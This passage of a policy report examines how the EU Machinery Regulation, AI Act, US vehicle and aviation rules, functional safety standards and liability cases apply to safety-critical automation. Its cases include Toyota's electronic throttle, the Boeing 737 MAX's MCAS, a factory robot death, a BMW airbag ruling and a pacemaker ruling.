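Both rules will apply from 20 January 2027, more than eighteen months before the AI requirements in the delegated acts must apply. Some manufacturers already hold certificates under the old directive. According to the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the minutes of an April meeting, these certificates remain valid until they expire, but a product that needs a new check for AI safety can get a supplementary certificate for that check alone.

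The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen model qualifies. Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because a trained network's behaviour evolved during training and the unpredictability that worries regulators remains after the parameters stop changing. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it stands to gain from a reading that requires more products to be checked.

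The wording, however, suggests that "self-evolving behaviour" means more than change during training. Every machine learning model changes during training, so if that were enough, the phrase would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats the two phrases as separate properties. The requirement to foresee a machine's "intended evolution" also makes more sense for a machine that changes after sale, and recital 12 of the regulation refers to machinery that can learn new actions.

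Intertek's argument from the rule's purpose is better. It points out that few AI systems keep learning in use, so the narrow reading would leave the category almost empty. That reading would also exclude a camera system that no longer learns but can still miss a worker in ways its developers cannot predict. A court could find this argument persuasive, but would have to stretch the rule's wording to adopt it.

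The Commission's guide to the regulation may eventually help, though it will not be binding. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. On 5 November, the Commission's experts approved four chapters of the guide, on subjects including seat belts and vibration. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the draft on AI safety functions.

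The answer may affect whether a system is high-risk as well as who inspects it. Article 6(1) of the AI Act makes a third-party check a condition of high-risk status, so a frozen camera system in a machine that no other category covers would be high-risk on the broad reading but not on the narrow one. The difference is smaller if the product belongs to Part B anyway, because the system is then high-risk on either reading, according to the Commission's draft guidelines. The manufacturer will probably need a notified body too, as long as no harmonised standard covers the system's AI.

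The self-tuning furnace controller probably falls outside this category, because it adapts without machine learning in the usual sense. The category covers only devices that combine adaptation, machine learning and a safety function, so it is much narrower than a general sensing-and-adaptation test.

### The dispute over moving machinery

Trade unions opposed the move to Section B. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift with an AI emergency brake. The system fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver has to brake. Afterwards, no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault.

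They object that the AI Act had binding rules for such systems, while the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent, and nobody knows how completely the delegated acts will reproduce the AI Act's rules. They accept that manufacturers can use AI Act standards in the meantime, but argue that manufacturers use a standard to meet a legal requirement, and it cannot supply a protection that the law leaves out. They also say that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicated work.

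In recital 42 of the Omnibus, the European Union's legislators reply that the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap if both applied to a machine, and that machinery is specific enough to justify a sectoral approach. They promise a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published by EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, describes the practical benefit: manufacturers don't need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine.

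The unions have the better argument about duplication. Article 43(3) already makes the AI requirements part of a product's existing assessment, so a lift manufacturer does not face two separate procedures either. In recital 37 of the same Omnibus, the legislators state that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them". For the products that stayed in Section A, they chose a milder remedy, requiring the Commission to specify by August 2027 where a product law protects people well enough to limit particular AI Act duties. They do not explain in the recitals why this would not have worked for machinery.

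The claim that the move leaves workers with a two-year gap is weaker. The AI Act's duties for products had not started to apply, and the Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028 for lifts and toys as well. The delegated acts for machinery must apply by the same day. If the Commission is late, however, the duties for machinery will start later than those for lifts, which begin automatically.

The forklift is also an uncertain example. If its detector is frozen and "self-evolving" has the narrow meaning, the brake is high-risk only if the forklift needs a third-party check for some other reason. If it needs no such check, the AI Act's high-risk duties would not have covered the brake even if machinery had stayed in Section A.

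## Who regulates safety-critical automation that is not AI?

Electronic stability control is probably not an AI system under the EU definition, but it has been compulsory in new light vehicles in the United States since September 2011. The US rule specifies what the system must sense, how it must compute its response and how the car must perform on a test track. Automation outside an AI definition is therefore still regulated, at least in cars, aircraft and medical devices, though many of the detailed engineering standards in these sectors are voluntary.

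### The stability-control rule

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, issued the rule in April 2007. Under NHTSA's *Standard No. 126; Electronic stability control systems* (2014), a stability control system must:

- brake the wheels individually to correct the car's rotation;
- use a computer with a "closed-loop algorithm" to limit oversteer (turning more sharply than the steering calls for) and understeer (turning less sharply);
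- determine the car's rate of turn, or yaw rate, and estimate how much it is sliding sideways;
- monitor the driver's steering;
- adjust the engine's torque when necessary;
- work at all speeds above 20 km/h, except in reverse or while starting up.

NHTSA therefore defined a regulated device by sensing and feedback 11 years before Congress wrote the first of the AI definitions compared above. Thermostats also sense and use feedback, but the rule doesn't cover them because its other criteria describe one function in one kind of product. The definition does not depend on whether people wrote the algorithm or whether the algorithm changes in use, so a stability controller built on a neural network would have to meet the same requirements.

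In the track test, a machine steers the car at 80 km/h. It swings the steering wheel one way and then the other, holds it there for half a second and returns it to the centre, which can make a car without stability control spin. The machine repeats this with larger and larger steering angles. One second after the steering ends, the yaw rate (how fast the car is rotating) must be no more than 35 per cent of its peak, and after 1.75 seconds no more than 20 per cent. A car that barely responded to its steering could pass both checks, so NHTSA added a third. At the larger steering angles, a car weighing up to 3,500 kg must have moved at least 1.83 metres sideways 1.07 seconds after the steering began.

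The test takes place on dry pavement and provokes oversteer, so it provides little evidence about understeer. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2011) explains that the definition and the test together ensure that the system limits both. Manufacturers must also give NHTSA documents on request, including a diagram of the system's logic and an explanation of how the algorithm limits understeer. The car must have a lamp that warns the driver of a malfunction. If the driver can switch the system off, it must normally come back on the next time the car starts.

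According to NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017), the technology saved 7,024 lives in those five years, including 1,949 in 2015. NHTSA started from the number of people who died in single-vehicle crashes in cars with stability control, *F*, and an earlier estimate of the share of such deaths that the technology prevents, *E*:

lives saved = *F* × *E* / (1 − *E*)

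For passenger cars in 2015, *F* was 1,411 and *E* was 0.378. The 1,411 deaths are the 62.2 per cent that stability control did not prevent, which implies that it prevented 857 more. The estimate is conservative because it leaves out all models on which stability control was optional, as well as crashes between vehicles. But the rule did not cause all of the savings, since manufacturers had fitted the system to many cars before they had to. NHTSA originally forecast that stability control would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once every light vehicle had it.

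Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, used police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015 to compare models from before and after their manufacturers made stability control standard. Cars with stability control had a 47.7 per cent lower risk of a single-vehicle crash that began with a rollover, after adjusting for speed and vehicle type. Webb did not check whether each system met the federal standard, so the result supports stability control in general, not the rule's particular thresholds.

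### How functional safety works

Few devices have their own federal rule. Where no such rule exists, engineers who design safety-critical controls often rely on functional safety, the discipline of making control systems fail rarely and safely, whatever technique those systems use. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998.

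The standard grew out of doubts about software. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, explains that engineers built safety logic from simple electrical relays until programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s. Many engineers opposed using these controllers for safety because they thought software was harder to understand and verify than relays, could hide faults for long periods and was too easy to change. There was also no accepted way to develop it. People now raise much the same objections to machine learning.

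Under IEC 61508, engineers begin with a hazard analysis, working out what could go wrong, how often it might happen and what the consequences would be. They then compare the risk with what the company, the authorities or society will accept. If the risk is too high, they add safety functions. Each function receives a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4, depending on how much it must reduce the risk.

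| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

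Suppose a furnace's ordinary controller lets it overheat dangerously once every two years, and the factory's operator will accept one such event in 400 years. A separate safety function (a temperature sensor, a small controller and a valve that shuts off the fuel) can then fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed. That is a failure probability of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range.

The engineers next estimate whether their design meets the target. If the valve sticks open once in 200 years on average and the factory tests it every year, a fault will go unnoticed for about six months. The valve is therefore out of action for 0.5/200, or 0.0025, of the time. If the sensor contributes 0.0015 and the controller 0.0005, the total is 0.0045, which narrowly meets the target. Testing everything twice a year would roughly halve the total.

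This arithmetic works for parts that break at random, but a programming mistake is present in every copy of a product from the first day, and nobody can estimate its failure rate this way. The SIL therefore also determines how strictly engineers must specify, write, review and test the software. After installation, the plant's owner must record failures and check that the function still meets its target.

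IEC 61508 is voluntary, and according to the consultancy Gofore (2025) it is widely used but not harmonised under any EU directive, so following it does not by itself create a legal presumption that a product is safe. Suppliers still have a commercial reason to follow it. Lundteigen notes that independent companies certify products against it, and most sector standards based on it assume that components have such a certificate or a documented record of safe use.

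### AI in functional safety standards

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, still current in early December 2026, rates software techniques for each SIL. One is "artificial intelligence – fault correction", in which a program uses AI to anticipate or correct faults. Another is dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system that has lost some of its hardware moves functions to the parts that still work. The standard rates both as neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SILs 2 to 4.

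The first entry concerns AI that corrects faults, not, for example, a network that detects pedestrians. The chip maker Analog Devices reads it too broadly in *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, taking it to mean that the standard recommends against any use of AI above SIL 1. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because developers may use the technique if they justify it and their assessor agrees. Still, the two ratings show how cautious the standard's drafters were about software that changes its own behaviour while running.

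In 2024 the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) dealt with AI more fully in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. India republished it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It contains guidance and no requirements. It defines an AI model so broadly, as a physical, mathematical or logical representation of something, that the equation for the heated room in the section on control engineering would qualify. This matters less than it would in a law, because the technical report sorts technologies by how well engineers can demonstrate their safety:

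- Class I technology can meet existing functional safety standards.
- Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and methods to achieve those properties.
- Class III technology cannot meet them, and engineers know of no adequate methods to make up for this.

A second scale, from A to D, describes how the technology is used. A neural network that triggers a car's emergency brake is at level A1, because it makes automated decisions within a safety function. If developers use AI only to help design the brake, the level is B1 or B2. Level C covers AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act.

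Like the OECD, the technical report warns that adaptation in use can undermine the original safety evidence. It adds that a model that keeps learning may become biased towards common situations over rare but critical ones. A frozen model avoids this drift, but if its training data left out an important case, it will be wrong about that case from the start.

The next edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes. The 2025 draft of its first part, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers Class I software, and Class II software if developers meet additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469. A technical specification, unlike a technical report, can set requirements. Under the draft, developers can apply SILs to the hardware that runs Class III software, but the draft does not extend the standard to the software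 itself. BSI's draft of the part on software lists Classes II and III together without making clear how the standard applies to them.

National committees finished voting on the new edition on 13 November 2026, according to the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The IEC's list of major changes to the software part does not mention the ratings for AI fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration. It includes a separate annex on "data driven systems", but in earlier editions that phrase referred to software that engineers configure with tables of data, such as railway signalling, so the annex may have little to do with machine learning.

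### Cars

In the US, NHTSA requires manufacturers to certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, but it does not approve models before sale. It can test cars afterwards and order a recall if a car violates a standard or has a safety defect. Its power to order recalls for defects covers all software, including functions that have no standard of their own.

ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, is voluntary in the United States. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could do so, and how easily the driver could control it. The resulting levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. If stability control wrongly braked one wheel on a motorway, the consequences could be severe and the driver might have no time to react, so engineers would normally assign level D.

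ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it is a poor fit for the pedestrian detector, which can miss a person in dark clothing even if every component works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise from a system's limited performance without a malfunction.

A binding US standard, No. 127, requires automatic emergency braking in light vehicles and includes track tests with pedestrian dummies. A car must pass these tests whether its detector is a neural network or a set of hand-written rules. According to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), NHTSA plans to revise the tests and the compliance deadline for manufacturers. It also plans to change the stability-control rule, which assumes that a human is steering.

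The gap is larger for self-driving cars. Sidley, a law firm, reports that NHTSA has begun considering how to measure their safety but is far from proposing a performance standard. This gap does not come from how US law defines AI, since self-driving cars would count as AI under almost any definition.

### Aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers face the strictest checks of the three sectors, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a design before airlines can use it. Under an FAA regulation for large aircraft, any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be extremely improbable, which the FAA interprets as about once in a billion flight hours. How well this works depends on the FAA's scrutiny. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, official inquiries found that this scrutiny had been inadequate.

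For software, manufacturers nearly always follow DO-178C, which the aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011. The standard is technically voluntary. The FAA recognises it as one acceptable way to show that software meets the regulations, but to use another method, a manufacturer would have to persuade the agency that it was as good.

DO-178C has five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, such as the flight controls of an airliner, and Level E is for software with no effect on safety. Developers of Level A software must meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 at Level D and none at Level E. They must trace every requirement through the design to the code and back, so that the program contains only what the requirements call for. They must also show that their tests exercise each condition in a decision and that each condition can change the outcome by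 itself.

This method suits fixed-rule software because engineers can explain why each line is there. It does not suit a neural network, which performs millions of multiplications but contains few explicit decisions, so tests could cover all of its code and reveal very little about when it will be wrong. Developers also cannot trace an individual parameter to a requirement, because no one chose its value.

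### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the term physiologic closed-loop control for devices that measure something about a patient's body and adjust treatment automatically. In an automated insulin pump, for example, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, a controller calculates a dose and the pump delivers it.

Manufacturers need the FDA's permission to sell such pumps, and must follow its rules on quality management and design. The international standard for these controllers, IEC 60601-1-10, is voluntary, although the FDA recognises it as a way to support an application. The standard applies to adaptive controllers and neural networks as well as simpler types.

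In 2023 the FDA also published non-binding guidance on the technical aspects of these devices. Much of it concerns failures of the control loop. If a patient sleeps on the glucose sensor, for instance, the pressure can produce a falsely low reading, and the controller may withhold insulin the patient needs. The FDA therefore advises manufacturers to consider how the device will detect bad data and what safe fallback mode it will use. It also warns that users may trust the automation too much or lose the skill to take over.

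Some of these devices adapt in use. Omnipod 5, an insulin pump that the FDA cleared in January 2022, revises its estimate of a person's insulin needs, based on their recent use, each time they attach a new pod, usually every three days. The pump would satisfy even the strictest version of the sensing-and-adaptation test, and the FDA could regulate it without first deciding whether it was AI.

### What AI law adds

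The table compares the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems with existing safety rules and standards, some of which are voluntary. The last column shows what else a manufacturer of safety-critical automation would have to do if the Act's duties applied.

| Duty | AI Act | Existing safety rules and standards | What the Act adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative | Extensive testing, but few general rules on training data | A lot for learned systems, very little for fixed-rule systems |
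| Logging | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life | Flight recorders in airliners, crash recorders in many cars, failure records under IEC 61508 | Records of ordinary operation |
| Human oversight | People must be able to monitor the system and, where appropriate, override or stop it | Warning lamps, manual controls and fallback modes, depending on the product | A general duty in place of separate rules for each product |
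| Transparency | Instructions must describe accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks | Manuals for users and technical documents for regulators | More information for users about performance |
| Risk management | Providers must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Hazard analysis and safety integrity levels | Mainly fundamental rights |
| Accuracy and robustness | The system must perform consistently and withstand errors | Track tests, failure-rate targets and software testing | Little for fixed-rule systems |

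Data quality is the clearest gap, but it hardly affects fixed-rule systems. The full requirements of Article 10 of the EU AI Act apply only to systems trained on data. For other high-risk AI systems, the article covers only testing data. Even if legislators expanded the definition of AI to include stability control, its manufacturer would have no training data to check.

Requiring longer logs would make more difference. US law specifies what a car's crash recorder must store but does not require manufacturers to fit one, while the EU requires recorders in new cars. These devices keep only a few seconds of data around a crash. A longer record could show that stability control had been braking the wrong wheel for weeks before anyone was hurt. Legislators could require such records in vehicle law without classifying stability control as AI.

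Human oversight is harder to apply to stability control, which acts within a fraction of a second, too fast for a driver to review its actions during a skid. The useful oversight happens beforehand, when engineers test the system, and afterwards, when a lamp warns the driver of a fault or NHTSA investigates a pattern of crashes.

Expanding the definition of AI would also do little to make engineering standards mandatory. Under the AI Act, too, manufacturers don't have to follow the harmonised standards if they meet the Act's requirements in some other way. To make a particular engineering practice compulsory, legislators have to write it into a binding rule, as NHTSA did for stability control.

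## What do liability cases about fixed-rule automation show?

Courts in the United States and Europe have dealt with liability claims over a car's throttle, an airliner's flight controls, an assembly line, an airbag and heart implants. Each device sensed something and acted on it under rules that engineers had written. None of the five disputes depended on whether the device learned, adapted or counted as AI.

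### How a claimant proves a defect

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. A claimant generally has to prove that the product had a defect when it left the manufacturer and that the defect caused the injury. The defect can be in the manufacture of one unit, the design of every unit or the warnings. Many states impose strict liability, which means the claimant does not have to prove carelessness. In Maine, for example, the goods must be in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to users, according to the Maine Business and Consumer Docket's *Order on Defendant Motion for SJ*. In design cases, courts often ask whether a safer design was feasible. In the EU, a claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given how the manufacturer presented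 it, how people would foreseeably use it and when it went on sale.

In Michigan, a manufacturer is also presumed not liable if it complied with federal safety standards, though the claimant can rebut this presumption. The presumption was among the issues in *Estate of Syron v. Ford Motor Co*, which Ford won because the driver had failed to put the vehicle in park (State Bar of Michigan summary, 2025).

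A new EU directive on product liability applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, and it requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale as one factor in deciding whether the product is defective. A claimant can still win if the product has no such ability.

### Toyota's electronic throttle

In 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry sped out of control in Oklahoma and hit an embankment. The crash severely injured the driver, 76-year-old Jean Bookout, and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Schwarz's family and Bookout blamed the car's electronic throttle.

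The throttle is a valve that controls how much air enters the engine, and so how much power it produces. In older Camrys, a mechanical linkage connected the throttle to the accelerator pedal. Starting with the 2002 model, Toyota used electronics instead. Two sensors measure the position of the pedal, a processor calculates how far the valve should open, and a motor moves it. Two more sensors measure the valve's actual position, and a PID controller corrects any difference from the calculated position.

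NHTSA had already asked NASA to look for an electronic cause of sudden acceleration in Toyotas. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) reviewed 426,911 complaints that NHTSA had received between 2000 and 2010 about all makes of vehicle, and classified 9,698 as unintended acceleration, including 3,054 about Toyotas. Complaints rose after publicity about the problem, but did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle.

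The engineers identified two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without recording a fault. In one, two electrical faults in the pedal sensors would together imitate a driver pressing the accelerator. In the other, the main processor's software would malfunction and the monitoring system would not detect it. They examined more than 280,000 lines of code for a path to the second failure and found none. They concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers reported, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

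At the Bookout trial in 2013, the claimants' main software witness described such a path. Michael Barr, an engineer who specialises in embedded systems, had spent about 18 months studying Toyota's code with a team. Barr, in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for that testimony, divides the failure into several steps:

- The processor runs 24 small programs, called tasks, and keeps a record in memory of which ones are active.
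- An error in a single bit of that record can stop a task.
- One task, which the slides call Task X, turns the pedal's position into a throttle command and also runs the five fail-safe modes.
- If Task X stops, another task keeps holding the throttle at the last command, whatever the driver does with the accelerator.

Testers stopped this task in a car with its cruise control set to 68 miles per hour. The car accelerated past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. A second chip could cut the engine's power when it detected a change at the brake pedal. But if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, it did so only after the driver lifted their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car. When the testers stopped each of the 24 tasks in turn, 15 of the failures went undetected in at least one test.

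Barr also disputed some of the information behind NASA's study. NASA's engineers had understood that the processor's memory could detect and correct errors, but it could not. Toyota had told them that the program used at most 41 per cent of its stack, while Barr calculated 94 per cent. The stack is an area of memory for temporary data, and it can damage neighbouring data if it overflows. NASA never received the code for the second chip, and neither had Toyota, which bought the chip from a supplier.

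These points weaken NASA's negative finding about the software, but they do not prove that the software caused the crash. Barr could not identify the specific defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. The evidence linking the software to this accident was circumstantial. Inspectors found no mechanical fault and no sign of a floor mat trapping the pedal. According to Koopman (2014), the claimants' other software expert, 150 feet of skid marks implied that Bookout was braking against an open throttle.

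In IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016), another software specialist argued that the testimony did not withstand technical scrutiny. That specialist's company had since worked for several car manufacturers. The tests are good evidence that a stopped task could hold the throttle open, but nobody found direct evidence that a task had stopped in Bookout's car. A civil jury only has to find that the claimants' account is more likely true than not.

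The jury found for the claimants and awarded $3 million in compensation, split equally between Bookout and Schwarz's family. It was the first jury to accept that an electronic flaw had caused a Toyota to accelerate, according to the Los Angeles Times (2013). The jury also found that Toyota had shown "reckless disregard", which allowed jurors to consider punitive damages (*Jury Finds 'Reckless Disregard' in Toyota Unintended-Acceleration Death*). Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could set those damages (Los Angeles Times, *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict*, 2013). The company denied that its cars had a safety defect and said that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

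The throttle did adapt slightly in use. Its software stored the resting position of the valve and the released position of the pedal, and it revised both from its own measurements as the car aged. NASA found that a poor connection in a sensor's return wire could raise the sensor's readings, and the software would gradually adjust its stored position to match. If the connection then recovered, the software would open the throttle a little, raising the engine speed by 200 to 500 revolutions per minute in neutral. The X-15's controller had the same basic weakness, since a stray electrical signal could change its settings. But the effect in the Toyota was far too small to explain the crash, and the claimants' case did not rely on it.

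### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too high while the pilot was flying manually with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

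The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. If that vane wrongly indicated a dangerously high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. The pilots could move the tail back with a switch, but after five seconds MCAS would act again. MCAS applied the same rule to the sensor reading each time and did not learn or adapt.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. According to Fortune's *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died* (2026), investigators found that in both accidents the plane's automated system repeatedly forced the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor, and the pilots could not regain control.

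Investigators also criticised how Boeing and the FAA had assessed MCAS. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause one. In a real failure, the crew would face several other warnings at once. The following month, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. Boeing's pilot manual had not explained the system. In November 2020, the FAA approved a redesign in which the software compares both vanes, does not act if they disagree, and pushes the nose down only once per event.

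Most of the families who sued over the Ethiopian crash reached confidential settlements with Boeing. Boeing accepted liability for that crash, so juries in the remaining cases only had to decide how much it should pay. On 12 November 2025, in the first of these trials, a federal jury in Chicago awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, an environmental consultant for the United Nations. The two sides had agreed to add 26 per cent interest, which brought the total to about $35.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Crash Victim’s Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (2025).

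In January 2026, the parties in another case settled shortly after jury selection, according to ch-aviation's *US jury awards $49.5mn in Boeing MAX crash case*. In May, a second jury awarded $49.5 million to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24. News Central TV's *Chicago Jury Awards $29 Million for Boeing Crash* reports that a Chicago jury has since awarded $29 million over the death of Michael Ryan. It also reports that Boeing has acknowledged that defects involving the software contributed to both crashes.

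Boeing had accepted liability, so these juries did not have to decide whether MCAS was defective or what a safer design would have been. The official investigations are much better evidence on both questions than the verdicts.

### A death on an assembly line

Wanda Holbrook repaired machines at a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches for pickup trucks. On 7 July 2015, a robot on one of the factory's production lines killed her. In *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan described what probably happened.

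Retractable walls divided the line into zones. Robots in one zone loaded parts into fixtures in the next zone, where other robots welded them. A robot from a third zone then removed the finished hitch. A worker who needed to enter a zone pressed a button at its door, which stopped the robots inside and raised the walls to keep out robots from the neighbouring zones. Sensors told the loading robots whether a fixture was empty. The sensors were so sensitive that a loaded fixture could register as empty if the part shifted by four millimetres.

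The robot that removed finished hitches had jammed while reaching over a lowered wall into the welding zone. Holbrook entered that robot's zone and climbed over the wall to free it. She should have gone back out and entered the welding zone through its own door. Because she didn't, the welding zone still had power. After she moved the jammed robot, the sensors apparently registered an occupied fixture as empty, and a loading robot brought in a new part and crushed her head.

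A programmable logic controller, a type of industrial computer, ran a fixed program that determined how the robots responded to the sensors and doors. Within hours of the death, the factory changed the program so that opening any door stopped the whole line. Holbrook's husband argued that Prodomax, which designed and programmed the line, should have programmed it that way from the start.

He sued for negligence as well as product liability. In September 2021, the court dismissed the negligence claim because it considered the controller's program to be a product, or at least part of the design of one. Under Michigan law, a person who sues over a product's design has to bring a product liability claim, and the state limits damages for those claims unless the manufacturer was grossly negligent. The ruling therefore reduced what the family could recover. Eric Alexander, who writes about product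 liability law, thinks this was the first decision to recognise software as a product under state law.

The court let the product liability claims against Prodomax continue. Prodomax argued that Holbrook had misused the line, but a manufacturer in Michigan is still liable for misuse it could reasonably foresee. Prodomax had installed the walls partly to stop people crossing between zones, so the court found that it had foreseen this misuse. When lowered, the wall stood only 37 inches above a platform beside it. The court did not decide whether the design was defective and accepted that the line might have been as safe as anyone could reasonably expect.

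### An airbag that mistook a bump for a crash

A German driver claimed that in April 2003 two side airbags in his BMW inflated without a collision, when the car hit a pothole or swerved on to an unpaved verge. He said the airbags injured an artery in his neck and led to a stroke. The lower courts rejected his claim, but in *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) found that they had applied the law incorrectly.

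According to expert evidence, hard knocks to the underside of the car caused vibrations very similar to those of a crash. The airbag system measured them and inflated the airbags, as its rule required. The appeal court found no manufacturing defect because the system had worked as its engineers had designed it to. The Federal Court of Justice agreed, but ruled that the design could still be defective.

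In German law, a manufacturer must take the safety measures that are technically possible and reasonable at the time of sale. The Bundesgerichtshof stressed that this standard is set by the best available technology, which may be ahead of the industry's usual practice. A safer design counts as available once it is ready for mass production, and the greater the danger, the more the manufacturer must be willing to spend. An expert had suggested placing ultrasonic sensors around the car to check that something had touched it before inflating the airbags. The appeal court had dismissed such improvements as too complicated and expensive, without enough evidence about their feasibility or cost.

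The manufacturer also argued that nobody could have known about the danger when it sold the car. But in May 1999, it had recalled an earlier model because the side airbags could inflate by mistake. It installed new software in those cars, revised the software again for the model that the claimant later drove, and believed that this had solved the problem. The court ruled that a manufacturer's mistaken belief that it has removed a danger does not make the danger unknowable.

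The manufacturer had changed the rule between models, but nothing in the judgment suggests that the airbag system changed its own rule while the claimant was driving. The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back to the appeal court to reconsider the design and the lack of a warning, so its judgment does not establish that the car was defective.

### Heart implants that might fail

A pacemaker senses the heart's own beats and sends an electrical pulse if one is late. An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart for dangerous rhythms and can deliver a shock. In 2005, according to Reuters' *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery* (2015), the maker of a series of pacemakers warned doctors that a seal inside could gradually degrade, draining the battery early. It recommended that they consider replacing the devices. German health insurers paid for operations and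 sued the company, by then part of Boston Scientific, to recover the cost.

The affected devices were 17 to 20 times more likely than normal to fail, according to Michelmores' *What constitutes a defective product*. If the normal risk was 1 in 1,000, then at 20 times that risk about 1 device in 50 would fail, and the other 49 patients would have had surgery to remove a device that would have kept working. Boston Scientific could therefore object that no one had shown any particular patient's device was faulty.

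The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this objection on 5 March 2015. According to In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety*, the Court ruled that if products in a series have a potential defect, a court may treat any of them as defective without proof that the individual product has the defect. The Court's press release, *Quando um dispositivo médico apresenta um defeito potencial* (2015), explains that the manufacturer must pay for a replacement if that is necessary to restore the level of safety people are entitled to expect.

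Some of the defibrillators had a different problem, and the company had advised doctors to deactivate a switch to address it. According to Courthouse News, the Court left the German judges to decide whether that was enough or whether those devices needed replacing too. In June 2015, Germany's Federal Court of Justice followed the ruling on pacemakers in *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik*, a judgment on the manufacturer's liability for replacement surgery. The German court emphasised how vulnerable the patients were and how much harm a failure could do.

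The claim about the pacemakers concerned a dangerous seal, not how the devices processed what they sensed. The seal would have been just as dangerous in a pacemaker that learned from its patient.

The ruling could still matter for software, because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes. If courts applied it to cars, owners might be able to recover the cost of correcting a dangerous throttle program before it caused an accident. But the ruling would not have solved the main difficulty in the Bookout case, because a claimant who has been in a crash must still prove that the defect caused the crash.

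### Would an AI law have covered these devices?

The result of the sensing-and-adaptation test depends on what "adaptive" means. If it means responsive, the test covers the throttle, MCAS, the assembly line, the airbag and the implants. If it means learning before release, the test probably covers none of them. If it means adapting in use, Toyota's throttle is the only likely candidate, because it relearned two positions. Toyota could argue that these positions were data and that the rule for using them never changed. The EU's definition of AI would probably exclude all of these devices, because people wrote their rules.

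Oddly, the strictest reading might cover the throttle because of a minor feature unrelated to the claim, but it would exclude MCAS, whose failures contributed to 346 deaths.

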